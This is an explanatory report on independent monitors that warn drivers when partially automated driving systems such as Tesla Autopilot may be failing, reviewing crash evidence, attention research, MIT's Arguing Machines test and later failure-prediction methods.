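# Independent monitors that warn drivers when an automated driving system may be wrong

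## What is a supervisor for an automated driving system, and why would a driver need one?

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on some roads while the person in the driver's seat remains responsible. The sensors and software that do this driving are the primary system. A supervisor, or monitor, is a second system that checks the primary system and warns the driver when it may be making an error. Ideally, the supervisor also indicates how likely the error is. There is little direct evidence on such supervisors. The case for them rests mostly on crash investigations, research into human attention (much of it in driving simulators) and a few prototypes. Most of that evidence concerns the problem supervisors are meant to solve rather than how well they solve it.

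A car might be steering itself along a highway at about 65 mph, keeping between the painted lines. Ahead, another road merges from the right, and traffic has worn away the paint where the two meet. For a moment, the clearest line in the camera's view is the edge of the paved wedge between the two roads, and the primary system starts to follow that line instead of the edge of the car's own lane.

### What the driver has to do

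The driver's duty at that moment depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), of which Levels 2 and 3 matter for a supervisor. At Level 2, partial automation, the system controls both steering and speed but recognizes only some of the objects and events on the road. The driver has to watch for the rest and correct the system immediately. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, summarizes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The driver may look away but must take control when the system issues a takeover request.

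Most systems on sale are Level 2, according to George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*.

SAE International illustrates the difference between the two duties with a fire alarm, which a person can respond to without having watched it. A Level 3 driver needs to be receptive in this way, whereas a Level 2 driver is not supposed to wait for an alarm.

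The standard includes a case close to the worn merge. A Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines meets a short stretch without them and continues by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it issues a takeover request. A Level 2 driver cannot count on such a request. The system may disengage, ending automated driving and returning control to the driver, or it may keep steering along the wrong line. The levels describe what a system is meant to do, not how well it does it. If a Level 3 system mistakes the wrong line for the right one, nothing prompts a takeover request. A supervisor could therefore help at both levels, but while a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, at Level 3 it would have to get the attention of a driver who is allowed to look away.

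Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, call this kind of error a silent failure, meaning that the system misses a hazard or plans a path into it and keeps driving without issuing a takeover request. They argue that at Level 2, silent failures are probably more common than failures that come with a request, and more dangerous. The driver has to notice the problem alone, with very little time left.

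### Why watching is hard

A fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018 resembled the example, but happened at an exit rather than a merge. A Tesla Model X was running on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car steered left out of its lane and into the gore, the paved wedge between the highway and an exit lane. The line along one side of the gore had faded. When the car steered left, it was 5.9 seconds and about 560 feet from the end of a concrete barrier, and it gave no warning. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead and began to speed up toward its set speed of 75 mph. The driver, whose phone had a game open, neither braked nor steered. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost the lane line or had picked out a stronger one on the left, but the investigators could not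 determine exactly why the car steered left.

The driver knew about the fault and had written to a friend four days before the crash that Autopilot had almost taken him into the median at that interchange. The car's logs contain two similar swerves in the preceding month, apparently at the same place. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds, but he did not do so the third time. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists the system's limitations, the driver's distraction and his overreliance on the automation as parts of the probable cause. Overreliance means depending on automation more than its reliability justifies, and a driver can overrely on a supervisor as well as on the primary system.

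People are generally bad at the job that Level 2 gives them, so the problem is not just one man's carelessness. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) traces the evidence back to the 1940s and 1950s, when the psychologist Mackworth studied radar operators and others who had to watch for infrequent signals. Their performance declined over time, and later work found that most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, is most likely when a task is long and undemanding and seldom requires a response, as is generally true of supervising a car on a highway. The paper cites one on-road analysis in which the car needed something from its driver only every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at 65 mph.

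The review gives two explanations, and both may be true. One is that concentrating on a dull task uses up attention, leading to a state the review calls passive fatigue. The other is that the mind wanders to something more interesting. These findings may not fully carry over to real roads, since 18 of the 20 papers reviewed used simulators and the review groups Levels 1 to 3 together as partial automation.

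Better automation does not obviously help. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating alerts for drivers, restates a long-standing observation that the more reliable the automation is, the less its human overseer knows about the situation and the less able they are to take over. A primary system that fails half as often should still mean fewer failures in total, but the driver is less ready for each one that remains.

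Carmakers already monitor drivers by sensing hands on the wheel or tracking the head and eyes. Many do it poorly, according to *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). On the Mountain View highway, Autopilot's settings allowed up to three minutes without hands on the wheel before the first alert. Even a perfect check of this kind monitors only the driver, so it cannot warn an attentive driver that the car has chosen the wrong path.

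### Why the primary system is a black box

At the merge, an attentive driver can't easily tell whether the software is tracking the lane reliably or is close to losing it, because the wheel holds steady and the dashboard looks the same in both cases. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, describe systems like Autopilot as black boxes that give the driver very little information about their limits, uncertainty and errors. They say this is because it is hard to extract an explanation from a machine-learning model and because companies are reluctant to reveal their products' uncertainty and mistakes.

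Drivers notice that they can't always tell what the automation has detected. Automotive World's *Lane centering problems may limit drivers' acceptance of automated systems* reported on test drives that the IIHS ran with several cars. Afterward, more than three-quarters of participants agreed that the systems detected moving vehicles ahead, but fewer than half agreed that they knew whether the automation had detected the lane markings, which are what matter at the merge.

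The obvious remedy is for the primary system to show the driver more. Lex Fridman, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued for this in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Fridman, 2018), which sets out seven design principles: share the driving between person and machine, learn from data in every component, sense the driver's state, share perception and control, adapt each car to its driver, treat flaws as something to communicate, and judge the experience as a whole rather than part by part. The fourth principle is the one that bears on supervisors. Under it, perception software should aim at "informing the driver of the system capabilities and limitations" rather than at navigating perfectly as a black box. The sixth extends this idea by having engineers concentrate on communicating limitations rather than removing them.

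Fridman thinks engineers hide a system's flaws partly because, in aiming for perfection, they come to see any visible imperfection as a design defect. Their employers also have legal worries. A carmaker might answer that it is better to fix a flaw than to reveal it. Fridman's reply rests on his view that driving perfectly is much harder than managing a person's trust and attention. The vigilance research gives some reason to doubt that managing trust and attention is easy.

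His principles are a proposal, which he illustrated with a prototype car. The car displayed the uncertainty in its perception and combined its views of the road and of the driver into a single estimate of risk. He found that simply showing the driver the world as the car perceived it worked better than warnings or vague signals of uncertainty. That is awkward for supervisors, which work by warning the driver, but he reports no experiment to support it, so it carries only the weight of an experienced builder's opinion. Wang and colleagues also point out that most displays explaining what a car is doing rely on its perception matching the real road, and in a silent failure it does not. A driver could still catch the mismatch by comparing the screen with the view through the windshield, but that takes attention, which is in short supply. A supervisor would make the comparison instead.

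### From sensor to driver, and what can go wrong

In a car with a supervisor, sensors record the road, and the primary system turns the sensor data into steering and speed commands. The supervisor uses those commands, the sensor data or both to compute a score for how likely an error is. When the score passes a threshold, a light, sound or vibration warns the driver, who has to notice the warning, understand it and act. Fridman and colleagues built such a supervisor around a second steering program and tested it on Tesla Autopilot.

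At the worn merge, every step from detecting the error to the driver's response can fail. Low sun may wash out what remains of the paint, and if the supervisor uses the same camera as the driving system, both systems may pick the same wrong line at the same moment, and the driver gets no warning. Even with a clear view, the supervisor may score the wrong line as safe or flag every harmless patch of old paint. A warning threshold set too high lets real errors through, while one set too low produces so many warnings that the driver learns to ignore them. The warning may appear on a screen while the driver is looking at a phone, or may give no indication of what the problem is. Finally, the driver may look up, see a road that seems normal, and do nothing, or may have stopped watching long ago because the supervisor had given no warnings.

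A supervisor must warn early enough for the driver to react. If one in the Mountain View car had needed two seconds of bad steering to detect the error, it would have warned the driver 3.9 seconds and 375 feet before the crash, when the car was already in the middle of the gore. The NTSB cites a finding by the US regulator that most crash events leave a driver less than three seconds to detect the danger and react. A supervisor that reacted to the faded paint could warn before the car began to swerve, but it would also warn at many places where the primary system would have steered correctly.

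Designers can also choose the form of the message. A warning is either on or off, while an uncertainty display shows how reliable the automation is at the moment, either continuously or in steps. For example, a bar might drop as the car approaches the merge. Both differ from a takeover request, which tells the driver to take control now.

### Three design choices

A supervisor can be independent of the primary system or built into the same product by the same maker. Tesla, for example, added a built-in alert in June 2018 for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the car detects unusual lane lines. A built-in monitor can use everything the maker knows, and the maker can easily connect it to the dashboard. But it may share the primary system's sensors, training data and blind spots, and the maker decides how openly to report possible errors. Independence should reduce these problems but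 not eliminate them, since two teams can make the same mistake.

Supervisors also differ in the data they use. A supervisor can use only the primary system's outputs, such as the steering angle, and compare them with what it would have output in the same situation. It can also use internal signals, such as the primary system's confidence in each lane line. At the merge, that confidence might drop before the steering changes. Outsiders can often measure outputs without the carmaker's help but usually need its cooperation to read internal signals, so an independent supervisor will tend to use only outputs.

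A supervisor can also either inform the driver or intervene, for example by braking or steering the car back into its lane. This report covers monitors that only inform, leaving the driving to the driver and the primary system. SAE International holds that systems that only warn of road hazards do not change the driver's role. The same reasoning should apply to warnings about the automation, so a Level 2 driver with a supervisor still has to watch the road.

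A supervisor also differs from the collision warnings that many cars already have, which detect obstacles rather than errors by the primary system. The Mountain View car had such a warning, but it gave no alert because Tesla had designed it to recognize vehicles, not the end of a barrier.

### How to score a supervisor

A few terms describe how good a supervisor is, and an example makes them easier to follow. Suppose a car passes 1,000 worn merges and the primary system fails at 10 of them. The supervisor warns the driver at 40 merges, including 8 of the 10 where the primary system fails.

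The two failures without a warning are misses. Recall is the share of failures that the supervisor flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The 32 warnings at merges where the primary system was not going to fail are false alarms. Precision is the share of warnings followed by a failure, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. Engineers tend to quote recall, but the driver experiences the low precision, because four out of five warnings are false alarms. Lead time is the interval between a warning and the failure it predicts. A warning that arrives half a second before the failure counts toward recall but is of little use to the driver.

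Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, so researchers often report a figure that does not depend on the threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the supervisor scored a failure picked at random from the 10 as riskier than an uneventful merge picked at random from the 990. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC does not guarantee high precision, because when failures are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

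All these figures are easier to compute from recordings than in a moving car. A driver who takes over at the warning prevents any failure that was coming, so it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the warning was right.

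## How did the MIT test with Tesla Autopilot work?

Fridman and colleagues at MIT tested their supervisor on recordings of hundreds of hours of people driving Teslas on Autopilot. They published the work as *Arguing Machines* in several versions between 2017 and 2019. It is one of the few direct tests of an independent supervisor on a car that people can buy. Nearly all of the evidence comes from running the supervisor on past drives, so no driver received its warnings. The researchers also built a version that ran in a car, but only as a demonstration.

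### Two systems and an arbitrator

In the arguing machines design, the primary system makes a decision, such as the steering angle. A second system, trained separately to do the same task, makes its own decision. Software called the arbitrator measures how far apart the two decisions are, and if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold, it prompts a human to step in. With a lower threshold, the human has to check more often, but fewer errors get through.

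The arbitrator needs only the two systems' outputs, so the design is suitable for a black box like Autopilot. It does not determine which system is right. The second system can be worse than Autopilot and still be useful, as long as it makes different mistakes. Fridman and colleagues call Autopilot "by far the superior" system in the narration to a demonstration video.

The researchers had two uses in mind for the gap. In a moving car, it could bring the driver's attention back to the road. Engineers could also use it offline to find rare and difficult scenes in thousands of hours of uneventful driving, then train better systems on those scenes.

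### A trial run on photographs

Before testing the idea on cars, Fridman and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that image-recognition programs sort into categories. The primary system was ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, and the second system was another network, VGG-16. The arbitrator flagged a photograph whenever the two networks' top predictions differed, which happened for 11,645 images, or 23.3% of the test set. The researchers assumed that a person would label every flagged image correctly.

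They scored the result by top-1 error, the share of images for which the first guess is wrong, and top-5 error, the share for which the right answer is not among the five best guesses.

| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| Both networks combined, no person | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Person checks 23.3% of images, chosen at random | 19.3% | 6.2% |
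| Person checks the 23.3% on which the networks disagree | 10.7% | 2.8% |

A perfect checker who looked at almost a quarter of the images at random would remove almost a quarter of the errors on average. Checking the same number of images where the networks disagreed removed more than half, so disagreement was a sign of a likely mistake. ResNet's first guess was wrong for 62.4% of the flagged images (the precision), and those images included 57.6% of all its wrong first guesses (the recall). On the top-5 measure, recall was 64.6% but precision was only 22.2%, because the networks' first guesses can differ even when both have the right answer among their five.

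Almost all of the improvement comes from the person, since combining the networks without one barely helps. The result therefore depends on how accurate the person is. If the person mislabeled one flagged image in ten, the top-1 error would be about 13% instead of 10.7%, which is still far better than ResNet alone. The top-5 improvement is easier to lose. If the person got more than about 22% of the flagged images wrong, the error would be higher than with no checking. The person labeling photographs also has no deadline, unlike a driver, who may have two or three seconds to respond.

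The remaining 10.7% are images for which both networks made the same wrong first guess. The networks differ in design but were trained on the same photographs.

### The second steering system

The primary system in the driving test was the first generation of Autopilot, which used a single forward camera and software from the supplier Mobileye. The recordings came from a larger project, which *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes as a naturalistic driving study. People drove as they normally would, with no experimenter in the car and no set tasks. Some used their own cars for more than a year and others borrowed one from MIT for a month. Cameras filmed the driver and the road ahead, while a recorder logged the car's position, motion and the messages on its internal data network (the CAN bus). By late 2017 the project had covered 122 drivers,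 29 vehicles of several makes and 511,638 miles.

Fridman and colleagues took 420 hours of driving from this collection in which Autopilot controlled both steering and speed, recorded in 16 Teslas. That is about 45 million video frames at 30 frames per second. The data include 6,500 disengagements.

The second system is a neural network that turns video directly into a steering angle, with no separate steps for finding lane lines or planning a path. It is small by current standards, with five layers that pick out visual patterns and four that turn those patterns into the angle. During training, the researchers adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between its angle and the car's actual angle.

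Most driving is straight ahead, so a network that was trained on all the frames could do well by always predicting an angle near zero. To avoid this, the researchers sorted the frames by steering angle into one-degree groups, from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right, and capped every group at the size of the smallest. This left about 100,000 frames for training and 50,000 for checking the result.

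They also compared five ways of preparing the video. A single color frame worked worst. Highlighting the edges in it helped, and adding earlier frames helped more. The best method subtracted frames from one another. If F(t) is the current frame, the network receives three images:

- F(t) − F(t−10)
- F(t−10) − F(t−20)
- F(t−20) − F(t−30)

Ten frames last a third of a second, so the three images together cover the past second. Anything that looks the same in both frames cancels out, so anything that has moved, such as a lane marking, stands out.

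The second system was only partly independent of Autopilot, although Fridman and colleagues describe it as independently trained. They trained it on stretches where Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane, so it learned to reproduce Autopilot's own steering angle. They reasoned that Autopilot leaves its lane only during a lane change or a disengagement, and that its steering the rest of the time can serve as the correct answer. Because the second system largely imitates Autopilot's good driving, a gap between the two suggests that Autopilot is steering unusually for that kind of scene. At the worn merge, this would help if Autopilot handled most such merges well. If Autopilot regularly drifted toward the wrong line and recovered without a disengagement, the second system could learn to drift as well.

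### From two steering angles to a warning

The arbitrator in the driving test, which the researchers call the disagreement function, is simple enough to calculate by hand. It processes one second of driving, or 30 frames, at a time.

First, it limits both steering angles to the range from −10 to 10 degrees, so a 25-degree turn counts as 10. It then divides each angle by 10 to get a number between −1 and 1. For every frame, it takes the difference between Autopilot's number and the network's, and it adds up the 30 differences. If the sum is above 10, it flags the moment as a disagreement. The researchers write only of "the difference", but they presumably mean its size, since otherwise differences to the left and right would cancel out.

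The sum can range from 0 to 60. A sum of 10 over 30 frames averages one-third per frame. Since a value of 1 stands for 10 degrees, the threshold corresponds to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees for one second.

A bigger gap triggers a warning sooner. Suppose that at the worn merge Autopilot starts following the wrong line, and its steering angle is suddenly 5 degrees away from the network's. Each frame adds 0.5 to the sum, which reaches the threshold of 10 after 20 frames, or two-thirds of a second. A car going 65 mph covers about 64 feet in that time. A steady gap of 3 degrees never triggers a warning because the sum stays at 9. Yet even a small steering error can take a car out of its lane if nobody corrects it.

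The 10-degree limit can also hide disagreements in sharp bends. If Autopilot steers 12 degrees to the left and the network steers 30, both count as 10 and the function finds no difference. This should rarely matter at highway speeds, for which the researchers designed the system.

### What 90.4% means

In the driving test's main result, the disagreement function classified short windows of driving with 90.4% accuracy. Fridman and colleagues drew the windows evenly from disengagement periods and from the rest of the recordings. They defined a disengagement period as the five seconds before a disengagement and the one second after it. A flag on a window of ordinary driving counted as a false alarm, and an unflagged disengagement window counted as a miss. The researchers tried different thresholds, and a threshold of 10 gave the lowest mean error rate, 9.6%, which corresponds to the 90.4% accuracy.

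The 90.4% figure is accuracy on a sample in which disengagement periods are about as common as ordinary driving, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers' abstract presents it as the share of disengagements that the system can predict, but that share is recall, which can differ from accuracy. If the 9.6% mean error rate is the average of the two kinds of error, the function could have missed 9.6% of the disengagement windows and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the others, or missed 4% and wrongly flagged 15.2%. The 90.4% is also not the precision, which would be much lower on a real road because disengagement periods are rarer there.

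The researchers also seem to have chosen the threshold on the same data they used to report the result. That usually makes a result look somewhat better than it is, but the effect is probably small because they had only one number to adjust.

A more serious problem is that the test may have treated the driver's own steering as Autopilot's. The final second of each six-second disengagement period comes after the disengagement, when the driver is already in control, so a flag in that second predicts nothing. Even before the disengagement, the steering angle on the CAN bus may partly reflect the driver's input, because a driver can end automated steering by turning the wheel. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), an analysis of 98 trips by two drivers in the same MIT project, links even small wheel rotations to Autopilot disengagements.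 In some windows, the function may therefore have compared the network with the driver instead of Autopilot. Leaving out the last second before each disengagement would have shown how much this matters, but Fridman and colleagues do not report doing so, and they do not break down the results by how early the flag came.

### Were the disengagements failures?

The paper is also inconsistent about which disengagements the 90.4% figure covers. In the abstract, Fridman and colleagues write that the system predicts 90.4% of the disengagements that people had labeled as challenging. In the introduction, they call these cases "tricky" and add that they would probably have led to injury if the driver had not dealt with them. But in their description of the test, they count all 6,500 disengagements, whether the driver or Autopilot initiated them, treat each one as a scene that a human could handle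 better, and mention no labeling. They revised the paper between 2017 and 2019 without resolving this. The 90.4% most likely applies to disengagements of every kind, because the description of the test is the better guide to what they measured.

Many of the 6,500 disengagements cannot have been failures. They happened over 420 hours, or about one every four minutes, and it seems unlikely that Autopilot came close to failing that often.

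In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) took a sample of 525 Autopilot takeovers by eight drivers in the same MIT project and grouped them by how the car moved in the ten seconds afterward. In the largest group, with 324 takeovers, the car was going 63 mph on average and neither slowed nor turned much. Drivers often take over simply because they are about to exit. Across all the groups, about 42% of the takeovers came less than a minute before the car reached a connecting road or left the highway network.

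The MIT group's labels also suggest that many disengagements are routine. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, another paper from Fridman's project, annotators reviewed 18,928 disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". The abstract of *Arguing Machines* may refer to labels like these, but neither number matches the 6,500 disengagements in the test.

The routine cases make the high accuracy harder to explain, since two lane-keeping programs have no obvious reason to disagree just because a driver wants to leave the highway. Lane lines may tend to split near exits, which would make the scene difficult for both programs. If so, the supervisor has detected a difficult piece of road, as intended. But the driver may instead have already started to turn the wheel, in which case the supervisor has detected the driver's own decision, and a warning about that is useless.

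Judging flags by disengagements also leaves out the errors that drivers don't notice, which are the ones for which a supervisor is most needed. If Autopilot drifted toward the wrong line and recovered by itself without anyone noticing, the recording contains no disengagement, so a correct flag at that moment would count as a false alarm.

The test scores the supervisor against when and where drivers took over, so its results also depend on who was driving. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer objected that MIT found its long-term participants partly through online forums, where Tesla enthusiasts gather, and that it screened and trained the people who borrowed its cars. He was disputing the group's claim that Autopilot drivers stay vigilant, and he acknowledged that a personal dispute with Fridman had affected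 his view of the work. His objection also applies to this test, because careful drivers who know Autopilot well may take over earlier than other people, or in different places.

### The prototype in the car

Fridman and colleagues also installed the supervisor in a Tesla Model S with the first version of Autopilot. A webcam on the dashboard filmed the road, and a Jetson TX2, a compact Nvidia computer, ran the neural network. A custom connection to the CAN bus supplied the car's steering angle. A 23-inch screen mounted over the center console showed the car's steering as one line and the network's steering as another. When the two differed by a large amount, the words "disagreement detected" appeared in red.

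The delay from the camera to the screen was less than 200 milliseconds. This adds to the time the sum takes to reach the threshold, so in the example of a 5-degree gap, the warning would appear almost nine-tenths of a second after the gap opened. The prototype showed that outsiders can run such a supervisor in real time with off-the-shelf parts and no access to Autopilot's software.

The researchers write that during a drive in the evening rush hour, the system appeared to work reliably and to help warn the driver several times. They give no count of correct and false warnings, and the drive did not show that the warnings help. In the video, they explain that the drive was meant to demonstrate real-time operation and that the evidence of predictive power is in the offline test.

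The researchers also acknowledge a mistake in the display. The red text became more intense as the gap between the two systems grew, which could easily give viewers the false impression that the systems were constantly disagreeing. An engineer who knows this can ignore a faint red glow, but an ordinary driver might conclude that Autopilot is always having problems, or stop looking at the screen.

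Neither the offline test nor the demonstration measured how drivers respond to the warnings, so the researchers have no data on whether the warnings would make drivers look up sooner, take over more safely or crash less. They also do not report how many false alarms per hour a driver would get, which could determine whether anyone leaves the system on.

### Later work on outside supervisors

Fridman and colleagues called the result promising and recommended further tests, on more Autopilot data and on the road. Fridman writes on the driving project's web page, *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, that he is no longer actively involved. Other researchers have used different methods to build on the general idea of watching a production car from outside.

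Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance*, built a supervisor called LKAlert for lane keeping assist, a feature that helps steer a car within its lane. LKAlert uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, and does not steer in parallel with the car. The model receives a dashcam image, data from the car's internal network (the CAN bus) and the output of a separate lane-finding program, then outputs a yes or no on whether the driver needs a warning. LKAlert is meant to warn the driver one to three seconds in advance, and it also gives a short reason, such as a sharp curve ahead. Wang and Zhou chose not to use the best lane-finding program available because many of the cars in their data date from 2019 to 2022, and a newer program would overestimate what those cars can detect.

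Researchers tested LKAlert offline on 1,000 samples, of which 456 called for a warning. 78% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 47% of the cases that needed one. Its accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 54.4% for a system that never warns.

This looks much worse than the MIT result, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly. Wang and Zhou counted large deviations from the center of the lane as well as disengagements, which improves on the MIT measure because it includes some errors to which the driver may not have reacted. But like the MIT windows, their data include moments after the trouble had begun, so not every correct warning was a prediction.

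*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the original idea of comparing a production car with an independent program. The study analyzed 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of real driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. A dashboard indicator in these cars shows whether lane keeping assist has detected the lane markings. The researchers compared this indicator with the confidence of a third-party vision system filming the same road and with how hard the driver was turning the wheel at the same moments.

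Nobody can say for certain whether the markings in any given second were good enough for a camera to detect. The researchers therefore used a method from medical testing, designed for diseases that have several imperfect tests and no perfect one. It estimates how reliable each of the three signals is from their pattern of agreement and disagreement. By this estimate, the dashboard indicator showed a problem in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to detect, while the third-party system's confidence was low in 80% of them.

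The researchers then looked at the seconds in which the indicator showed the lane as detected, the third-party system had low confidence and the driver was not in control. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in its lane varied about 60% more than when the indicator and the third-party system agreed. Unlike the earlier evidence, this association between disagreement and less steady driving does not depend on when drivers chose to disengage. However, the analysis still used recordings, and drivers received no warnings. The reliability estimates also assume that errors in the three signals are independent once the condition of the markings is taken into account, which may not be true when two cameras face the same low sun.

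## How else can a monitor estimate that the primary system is about to fail, and does it need access to the inside?

Fridman and colleagues estimated the risk of an error by running a second steering system beside the first. A monitor can also learn from the primary system's past errors, measure how uncertain the primary system is, check whether a scene is unlike the training data, or look for signs of trouble in the car's motion and planned path. These methods overlap, and they differ in how much the carmaker has to share. The evidence suggests that a monitor can do well without seeing inside the primary system's neural networks, but it may still need things that only the carmaker has, such as the planned path or a large record of failures. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators and tests on recordings, and no driver received a warning in any of the car tests.

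### Learning from past errors

The most direct method is to collect cases where the primary system failed and train another network to recognize similar situations. That network only has to predict whether the primary system is likely to fail, so it does not need to be able to drive.

In an early example, *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict from camera images when a drone's vision software would misjudge which flight paths were clear. The correct answers for training came from a stereo camera, which measures distance more reliably. When the predicted risk passed a threshold, the drone dropped its plan and made a short series of emergency movements.

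Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) applied the idea to cars in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. They built their own primary system, a network that chooses a speed and a steering-wheel angle four times a second, using front-camera video and the car's recent speed and steering. They divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on one part, ran it on another, and used the differences between its choices and the human driver's as training examples for the failure predictor. They kept the last part for testing both networks. The failure predictor needed separate training data because a network does unusually well on examples it has already seen, so the driving network's errors on its own training data would make it look more reliable than it is.

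A failure was any moment when the network's steering-wheel angle or speed differed from the human's by more than a set amount. The strictest definition set this at 5 degrees or 2 km/h, and the loosest at 10 degrees or 5 km/h. The predictor predicted whether a failure would happen within the next two seconds.

Hecker and colleagues tested the predictor by imagining a car that hands the riskiest scenes to a human and comparing it with one that hands over at regular intervals for the same total time. With the human driving 10% of the time, the predictor improved safety by 6.9% under the strictest definition, 23.1% under a middle one and 52.5% under the loosest. They suspect that noise in the recorded steering and speed has too much influence when the definition is strict.

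They do not explain how they calculated these percentages. The gain reaches 349.9% when the human drives 40% of the time, so it cannot be a percentage reduction in failures. It may be the increase in driving time per failure. If so, 52.5% means about a third fewer failures than with regular handovers, and 6.9% means only about 6% fewer.

The predictor also did better than a monitor based on dropout, a way of measuring a network's uncertainty, though this result appears only in a graph. The definition of failure is a bigger concern. The driving network had no route to show whether the human was about to turn, and many of its failures were at intersections. Even a good driver would "fail" this test by going a little slower than the person in the recording. But the definition does not depend on anyone taking over, so it includes errors that the MIT test would have missed.

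An outside party could build such a predictor, since it needs only a camera and the car's speed and steering. Collecting the failures is harder, because an outsider usually has no copy of the carmaker's software and has to wait for failures on the road. Hecker and colleagues could run their own driving network on recordings of human driving and count every difference between the network's output and what the human did. The predictor also learns the faults of one system, which a software update can change.

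### Measuring the primary system's uncertainty

A network's confidence in its answer can be high even when the answer is wrong, so researchers have looked for better measures of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from natural variation, such as noise in a camera image, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge. For example, a network may have seen too few merges with worn lane markings in training, and more examples could reduce its uncertainty about them.

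Monte Carlo dropout is one way to measure uncertainty. The monitor runs the same image through the network repeatedly, switching off a different random selection of the network's units each time. At the worn merge, ten runs might give steering angles from 1 degree right to 4 degrees left. That spread suggests more uncertainty than ten nearly identical angles would.

A deep ensemble does something similar with several complete networks. Engineers train the same design several times, typically five, from different random starting points, and measure uncertainty by the spread of the networks' answers. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), notes that dropout can require up to 100 runs for each image, whereas an ensemble needs only five. However, an ensemble of five networks requires five times as much training.

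Both methods require the primary system's own network, and an ensemble also requires its training data, so they suit a built-in monitor but not one without that access. An outside monitor could use an ensemble of substitute steering networks, but the spread of their outputs would measure how hard the scene is for the substitutes rather than for the primary system.

Kuhn cites work by Filos and colleagues in which an ensemble of path planners detected 97.5% of the planned paths that would have led to a crash. He does not give the false alarm rate that accompanied this recall. Ensembles can also miss errors that their members share. Five networks trained on the same data can all follow the wrong line at the merge, and the monitor then gives no warning because the spread between their plans is small.

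### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Networks tend to make more mistakes on scenes unlike those in their training data. A novelty detector is designed to recognize such scenes without being trained on examples of failures. One common type, the autoencoder, is a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary driving, it rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so the rebuilding error can serve as a warning score. SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2020, monitors driving systems this way.

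An outsider could build a novelty detector with a separate camera, without waiting for failures. But the detector would learn what is familiar from the outsider's own recordings. Without the primary system's training data, it could fail to flag a scene that is new to the primary system.

The results so far are mixed. Kuhn describes an experiment by Richter and Roy in which a small autonomous car used an autoencoder to flag every hallway it had not trained in as unfamiliar. But the new buildings often looked very different, even in floor color. Roads tend to resemble one another more, so unfamiliar ones may be harder to detect.

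*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested a monitor modeled on SelfOracle in a driving simulator. The monitor's AUROC for predicting collisions was 0.579 in highway traffic, close to guessing, and 0.714 at an intersection. This is only weak evidence about SelfOracle, because the tested version reconstructed messages between parts of the driving software instead of camera images.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, built a statistical model of the primary system's internal activity on its training data, then scored new frames by how unusual the activity was. For a network that maps lanes, the AUROC ranged from 0.636 to 0.729, depending on which part of the network they measured. For a network that plans the car's path, it was 0.500 and 0.526, which is no better than chance or barely better.

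This is likely because unfamiliar scenes and difficult scenes are not the same. The primary system may still mishandle merges with worn lane markings even if its training data contains hundreds of them, while a truck with a strange paint job may be new to it but easy to follow.

### Predicting failure from motion and the planned path

Kuhn's own monitors treat the car as a black box and learn from its disengagements. BMW gave him recordings from six months of test drives in and around Munich, with a safety driver at the wheel. He extracted the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and an equal number of ten-second sequences of uninterrupted driving. Some disengagements were automatic, and in others the safety driver took over after judging the situation too dangerous or complex. These disengagements are probably a better guide to failures than the MIT ones, many of which were routine.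 Kuhn notes, however, that not all of the BMW disengagements would have ended in a crash.

His simplest monitor uses five measurements of the car's motion: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and rate of turning. Ten times a second, a small network uses the last three seconds of these measurements to estimate the probability of a disengagement. The monitor reached an AUROC of about 0.85.

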